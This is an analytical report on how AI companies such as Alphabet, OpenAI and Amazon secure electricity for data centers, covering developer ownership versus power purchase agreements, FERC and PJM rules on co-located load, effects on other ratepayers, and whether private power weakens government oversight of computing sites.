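Google has also saved time through contracts. On a November 12 investor call (Alphabet, 2026), Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of energy and power, said the company had cut the time it takes to negotiate and sign a PPA by roughly 80%. It did this by standardizing the process with LevelTen, which runs a marketplace for PPAs. Google has also included 1 GW of demand response in its contracts with utilities, agreeing to use less power when the grid is short. Corio said this flexibility lets data centers connect sooner.

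The remaining advantage of ownership is control over changes. If Google wants to enlarge one campus and postpone another, it can move Intersect's staff and equipment between them without negotiating with a supplier. It also does not have to compete with other customers for Intersect's next project. OpenAI had no such control at Abilene, where the developer went on to build for Microsoft. Corio similarly said that market changes had led Google to consider how to "gain more direct control of our pipelines". This advantage is plausible, but Alphabet has not said how many months it saves.

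### Capital and flexibility

An owner has to fund a plant before it produces anything. This matters most for solar and batteries, where construction accounts for most of the lifetime cost. For the West Texas example, the figures from Newkirk and colleagues imply a lifetime cost of about $2.5 billion in present value. Solar costs rise almost in proportion to size, so a 1 GW data center with the same kind of supply would need nearly $20 billion. A mixed site should need less, but still several times what Alphabet paid for Intersect.

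Alphabet can afford to own power plants more easily than most companies, although its spending has begun to strain its cash flow. In July it raised its forecast for 2026 capital spending to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). Its free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell by 74.1% from a year earlier. If Alphabet puts more money into solar plants, it will have to spend less on chips or borrow more.

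Cheap borrowing is an advantage for an owner like Alphabet. In the model, the discount rate affects the cost of solar and batteries more than any other input tested. Alphabet sold $20 billion of dollar bonds in the first quarter of 2026 at an average interest rate of 4.80%, and few power developers could borrow on those terms. Good reported that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies told clients hyperscalers are an attractive source of capital for developers because developers need so much of it. However, a long contract with Google would also help a developer borrow, because lenders could count on Google to pay.

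Contracts also tie up less capital than ownership, but their flexibility is limited. Alphabet reports energy agreements with terms of two to 26 years and obligations that run until 2054. They generally include substantial fees for ending an agreement early and take-or-pay provisions, under which Google pays for a minimum amount of energy even if it doesn't use it. If demand for AI computing fell, Google would still owe payments under these contracts. An owner would be left with the plants, but could sell them or their output.

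Google has kept signing contracts on a large scale. On its energy call the previous year, Alphabet said Google had signed more than 170 agreements since 2010 to buy over 22 GW of clean energy. The two Texas sites it has announced with Intersect are small by comparison.

Alphabet also helps suppliers buy equipment. Some power plant parts take years to arrive, and a developer may not want to order them before it has a customer. Alphabet has guaranteed up to $7.6 billion of such orders for its future power agreements, and might receive some of the equipment if it had to pay. The limit was $5.7 billion at the end of 2025, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to the company's accounts. Alphabet has agreed to risk more on other companies' equipment than it paid for Intersect. Like ownership, the guarantees let work start early, but they don't require Alphabet to finance the whole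 plant. They are also short, with terms that ran only to September 2026.

The strategy Google described in November is consistent with this mixture. Corio described behind-the-meter supply as a "practical and efficient bridge" to getting power quickly, where local rules permit it. She said the grid still offers scale, diverse supply and lower costs over the long term. She described Intersect as Google's in-house development team and listed it alongside utilities, plant owners and other developers. In October, Google had also expanded an agreement with Voltus from a 100 MW pilot to 1 GW of virtual power plants in PJM's territory. A virtual power plant coordinates many small resources, such as batteries and customers who agree to use less power, so that the grid operator can rely on them like a power station.

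A site may need a solar plant as a bridge to a grid connection for only a few years, but the plant lasts about 25. If Google later connects the site to the grid, it can keep using the plant or sell the surplus. But the benefit of getting power sooner all comes at the beginning, and after that an expensive plant has to compete with grid power. This favors sites with good wind and sun, such as the Texas Panhandle, over the fully off-grid sites in the model.

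### Will other companies buy developers?

Analysts disagreed in January about whether others would copy Alphabet. Peter Gardett, chief executive of the market data company Noreva, told Good that few similar deals could be done at this scale. He expected technology companies to make smaller purchases that fill particular gaps in their power supply. Prashant Khorana of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie thought minority investments in developers, like Google's earlier stake in Intersect, were "really likely".

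Several arrangements already fall between a PPA and a purchase. Google is paying to restart Duane Arnold, NextEra's nuclear plant in Iowa, as well as buying its output. The power company AES plans to develop generation for a large data center customer, then transfer the site to that customer while keeping a PPA. The customer would get control of the site without buying a whole developer.

Khorana saw a stronger case for newer cloud companies such as Crusoe and Lambda, which build data centers and rent out computing, to buy power developers. With enough cash, he said, they could buy several and bring multi-gigawatt project pipelines in-house instead of paying a premium for power. These companies have fewer sites than Google, so a late connection hurts them more. They also have less money and weaker credit, which makes owning power plants more expensive for them.

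## What the deals show about computing as strategic infrastructure

People who call computing power "strategic infrastructure" may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

- A company must control it to compete. The evidence would be rivals falling behind because they lack that control. Alphabet's purchase of Intersect and OpenAI's position at Abilene both bear on this.
- A state treats it as a matter of national power. The evidence is what governments say, pay for and compel. Among the deals, the federal loan for the Crane reactor is the clearest case.
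- It is a shared system with public obligations, like a water network. The evidence is its effect on other users and the duties that the law places on large ones. The dispute over Amazon's campus at Susquehanna was mainly about this.

### Control or shortage?

A shortage of electricity would explain why companies are buying power plants for computing even if computing were not strategic, so the purchases alone don't show that it is. An aluminum producer whose machines stood idle for lack of power would also have a good reason to buy a generator.

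Plenty of evidence points to a shortage. Only 14% of the US generation and storage capacity that applied for a grid connection between 2000 and 2018 was operating by 2023, according to the Milken Institute. PJM's capacity auction for 2027/2028 fell 6.6 GW short of what the grid operator needs for reliability (FERC, 2026). The Milken Institute also cites the research firm Cleanview, which counted 46 planned US data centers, totaling about 56 GW, that would generate their own power. Developers announced 90% of those projects in 2025. This sudden increase looks more like a reaction to long connection queues than a settled belief that AI companies must own their power supply.

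Once grid connections become quicker, companies should go back to contracts if ownership is only a way around the queue, but keep buying developers if they need control. Google calls behind-the-meter supply a bridge and continues to sign power purchase agreements, which favors the shortage explanation. In favor of the control explanation, the Milken Institute points out that Intersect could have served many buyers and now works for one.

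Access to power matters, but an AI company can get it without owning a plant. OpenAI owns none of the infrastructure at Abilene, yet it trains some of the most capable models. A temporary shortage could still have lasting effects. The grid upgrades that Crane needs may take until 2031, and an AI company that is short of power for five years might never catch up.

### What the US government says and what it can do

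The Department of Energy's *Crane Restart* page lists the loan's purposes as "powering data centers, supporting economic growth, and helping to win the AI race." In his March 4, 2026, proclamation, *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, President Trump wrote that data centers support the country's "economic and national security."

The legal powers behind these aims are narrower. The loan makes the government Constellation's creditor but gives it no authority over Microsoft's computing. According to FERC (2026), an order to PJM, the Energy Secretary used section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act in October 2025 to direct FERC to consider new rules for large customers. That section lets the Secretary propose a rule, but FERC decides whether to adopt it. Under the Federal Power Act, FERC considers whether rates and terms are just, reasonable and free of undue discrimination. That test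 does not include winning a technology race, and FERC's order to PJM discusses reliability and affordability instead.

*Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that FERC's response in June 2026 stopped short of what the administration wanted. The Department of Energy (2026) still applauded the response.

The government has used compulsion in one case that affects these deals, when the Energy Department ordered Constellation to keep the Eddystone plant running. Eddystone supplies the whole grid, and the order did not reserve any of its power for AI. So although the government treats AI's power supply as a national matter in its statements and lending, it has used only its ordinary powers over energy.

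### How one data center changes everyone else's bill

Power lines and substations cost about the same to own regardless of how much power flows through them. Customers share that fixed cost, usually in proportion to their demand at peak times. Suppose a grid costs $900 million a year and its customers have a combined peak demand of 9,000 MW. They then pay $100,000 a year for each megawatt. Suppose a data center that needs 1,000 MW then joins the grid.

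| Case | Shared cost per year | Demand that pays | Charge per MW | Other customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $900 million | 9,000 MW | $100,000 | $900 million |
| It joins and pays for its own upgrades | $900 million | 10,000 MW | $90,000 | $810 million |
| It joins and everyone shares upgrades costing $300 million a year | $1,200 million | 10,000 MW | $120,000 | $1,080 million |
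| After those upgrades, it switches to its own plant and stops paying | $1,200 million | 9,000 MW | $133,333 | $1,200 million |

A data center that pays its full connection costs saves other customers $90 million a year, because it also pays part of the cost of existing lines. If all customers share the cost of the upgrades, the others gain only when those upgrades cost less than $100 million a year. They fare worst when a customer leaves after the grid has expanded to serve it. A data center that never connects doesn't raise their grid charges, but it also doesn't help pay for existing lines.

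A data center that has its own plant and keeps its grid connection as a backup is a harder case. PJM's rules let such a customer subtract the plant's output from the peak demand that determines its transmission charge, a practice called netting, as JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Establish New Rules and Guidelines for Co-Located Load* explains. If the plant fails, PJM must still serve the customer, even though it hasn't planned lines or bought reserves for that demand. Industrial companies defended netting before FERC, arguing that charges should follow actual use of the grid and that, without netting, a factory that builds a generator would be worse off than one that cuts its demand. FERC answered in its *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026) that a customer entitled to full service at any time benefits from the grid even when it isn't drawing power.

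To show how large the upgrades can be, environmental groups told FERC that a 1,000 MW data center might contribute $203 million toward a $5.08 billion set of transmission projects. They said other customers would have to pay the rest. Their argument is overstated because such a large set of projects also serves other needs. FERC declined to decide how to divide upgrade costs in that case.

When a data center buys the output of an existing plant, other customers compete for what remains, which raises the price of electricity if supply is short. A data center avoids this if it adds as much new generation as it uses, during the same hours. Any surplus it sells can lower prices.

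### Annual matching and on-site power

The timing matters because many companies claim to run on clean energy when they only buy as much of it over a year as they use. This annual matching leaves out what *Certificates without Electrons?* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) calls the "timing wedge", the electricity that a data center consumes when its clean supply falls short.

A data center that draws a steady 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh a day. If a solar farm produces the same amount in eight hours, the data center can use only 800 MWh of that power as the farm produces it. The data center must draw the other 1,600 MWh it needs from the grid, often from gas or coal plants.

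In Golden and colleagues' model, the wedge is largest for a company that buys only renewable energy certificates, which are claims to clean power that it may never receive. The wedge is smaller with a power purchase agreement and close to zero with on-site generation and enough storage. The model also predicts that on-site supply leads to the most new plants, because the data center takes on more of the developer's financial risk. Golden and colleagues did not test that prediction. The predicted effect depends on who bears the risk, so a contract with a fixed payment might produce it without co-location.

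They then compared areas near AI companies' data centers with other areas, before and after the release of major AI models. The method, difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups of areas would otherwise have followed the same path. They found three effects:

- Local power quality worsened by about as much as a rise from one outage a year to between 1.5 and 2.
- Fossil fuel generators within 20 miles each produced about 6 MWh more per hour two months before a release, during training, and about 5 MWh more two months after it.
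- Wholesale prices rose by up to 25% in one PJM zone and by less than 2% in another.

The price figures are calculated from an estimated supply curve, and the 25% looks unreliable. The formula divides the percentage rise in demand by the elasticity of supply, which measures how readily generators increase output when prices rise. The study lists an elasticity of 31.64 for that zone, so a 25% price rise would require demand to rise by about 800%. Either the figure or its units are probably wrong.

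Where data centers had their own generation, local power quality improved after model releases instead of worsening. This supports the idea that on-site plants absorb sudden swings in demand. But only 87 of the 12,488 facilities in the study had such plants, and companies may build them in places that differ in other ways. Gas plants could also produce this benefit, so the result is weak evidence about clean energy.

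### Who has to pay

On the day of the proclamation, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They agreed to build, bring or buy new generation for their data centers and to pay for grid upgrades, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The American Public Power Association quotes a looser phrase, "new or otherwise additive" generation, which might cover a deal that keeps an old plant open, such as Meta's contract for the Clinton plant.

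Trump declared that the pledge carries out national policy, but it is voluntary and does not bind the companies. Maryland's advocate for utility customers asked FERC to make PJM show that its plans met the pledge's standards. FERC declined to delay its decision and mentioned the pledge only in a footnote.

Texas enacted SB 6 in June 2025. The law requires behind-the-meter customers above a certain size to pay retail transmission charges and requires the state to review co-located generation. The Public Utility Commission of Texas decides how to set the charges, so the effect on bills depends on the commission's rules. SB 6 matters more to Alphabet than FERC's rules do because Intersect operates mainly on the ERCOT grid, which is outside FERC's authority over wholesale markets.

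In February 2026 PJM proposed to allow netting only at sites with no more than 50 MW of generation, so a customer that served 50.1 MW from its own plant would have lost the whole benefit. In June FERC accepted the 50 MW figure but applied it to demand. Every customer can subtract up to 50 MW and pays charges on the rest, so a 1,000 MW data center could avoid charges on only 5% of its demand. Customers that already use netting can continue until December 18, 2028, or until their existing contracts end. PJM had until mid-August to file rules matching FERC's decision.

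Larger sites can instead limit how much they take from the grid. They can reserve a fixed amount of firm power, even zero, or take power that PJM may cut off in an emergency. Commissioner Judy Chang warned that a site that reserves zero could pay little or nothing toward a grid that still benefits it, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026). FERC put off deciding on an extra charge until it sees how customers use the new services.

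FERC's wider rules on large customers are less settled. On June 18 it ordered six grid operators to justify or reform how they connect these customers, but the orders did not change any rules (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

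PJM had wanted to interrupt service to large customers that did not bring matching new generation. On October 9 FERC rejected most of that plan because it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The grid operators filed new proposals on November 16, which were still pending at the start of December. PJM now wants to study large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

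### Can governments still see the computing?

Governments that want to oversee the most capable AI models could do so through computing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that large computing sites are detectable, that authorities can count chips and deny access to them, and that only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Electricity use makes a large data center easier to detect, because the site normally appears in the records of a utility and a grid operator. Either could also refuse or delay its connection.

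A site with its own power and no grid connection doesn't have to wait in a queue or get a utility's approval. The Milken Institute notes that it also falls outside the retail relationships that state commissions oversee. In Memphis, xAI even started running its own turbines before it had permits.

Other traces remain, such as land purchases, construction, cooling equipment and chip orders. A large site like Meitner, which needs housing for up to 3,500 workers, is hard to hide. Golden and colleagues used a commercial database that lists the location, owner and capacity of thousands of data centers and identifies those with their own generation. But they could confirm where and when only four AI models were trained. Finding a site is thus much easier than learning what runs inside it, which a utility's records would not show either.

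Private power therefore weakens governments' ability to approve or delay a site more than their ability to find it. Having one owner for a data center and its power plants could even make enforcement simpler. At Meitner, Alphabet would be responsible for both, while at Abilene a regulator would have to deal with a landowner, a developer, Oracle and OpenAI.

Evidence is mixed on how concentrated computing is among a few companies. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) projects that six large technology companies will use 239 to 295 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030. That would be between a quarter and a third of the roughly 945 TWh forecast it cites for all data centers. The most advanced AI computing is probably more concentrated than that, but the six include Apple and leave out OpenAI and xAI. Fewer than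 ten regions account for nearly two-thirds of the projected demand.

### Concentrated ownership

A company that owns the chips, the buildings and the power plants can decide who uses them, and competitors may struggle to build an alternative. The Milken Institute warns that energy regulators and competition authorities work separately, and that neither's rules suit a merger that spans both fields. It also reports that Amazon outbid Puget Sound Energy, a utility with many low-income customers, for a solar facility.

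However, contracts and leases already concentrate access to electricity and data centers. Data center operators signed 43% of all clean power purchase agreements in 2024, and the five largest hyperscalers have contracted for more than 40 GW of renewable power in the United States. Amazon has most of Susquehanna's capacity under contract without owning any of the plant, and Oracle controls the Abilene buildings through a lease.

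The main difference between contracting for power and owning the plant is that other buyers can bid for the power when a contract ends, whereas an owner never has to offer it. Alphabet's purchase adds little to concentration for now, because Google still secures most of its power through contracts. Concentration would be a more serious concern if several hyperscalers bought developers and stopped them from building for anyone else.
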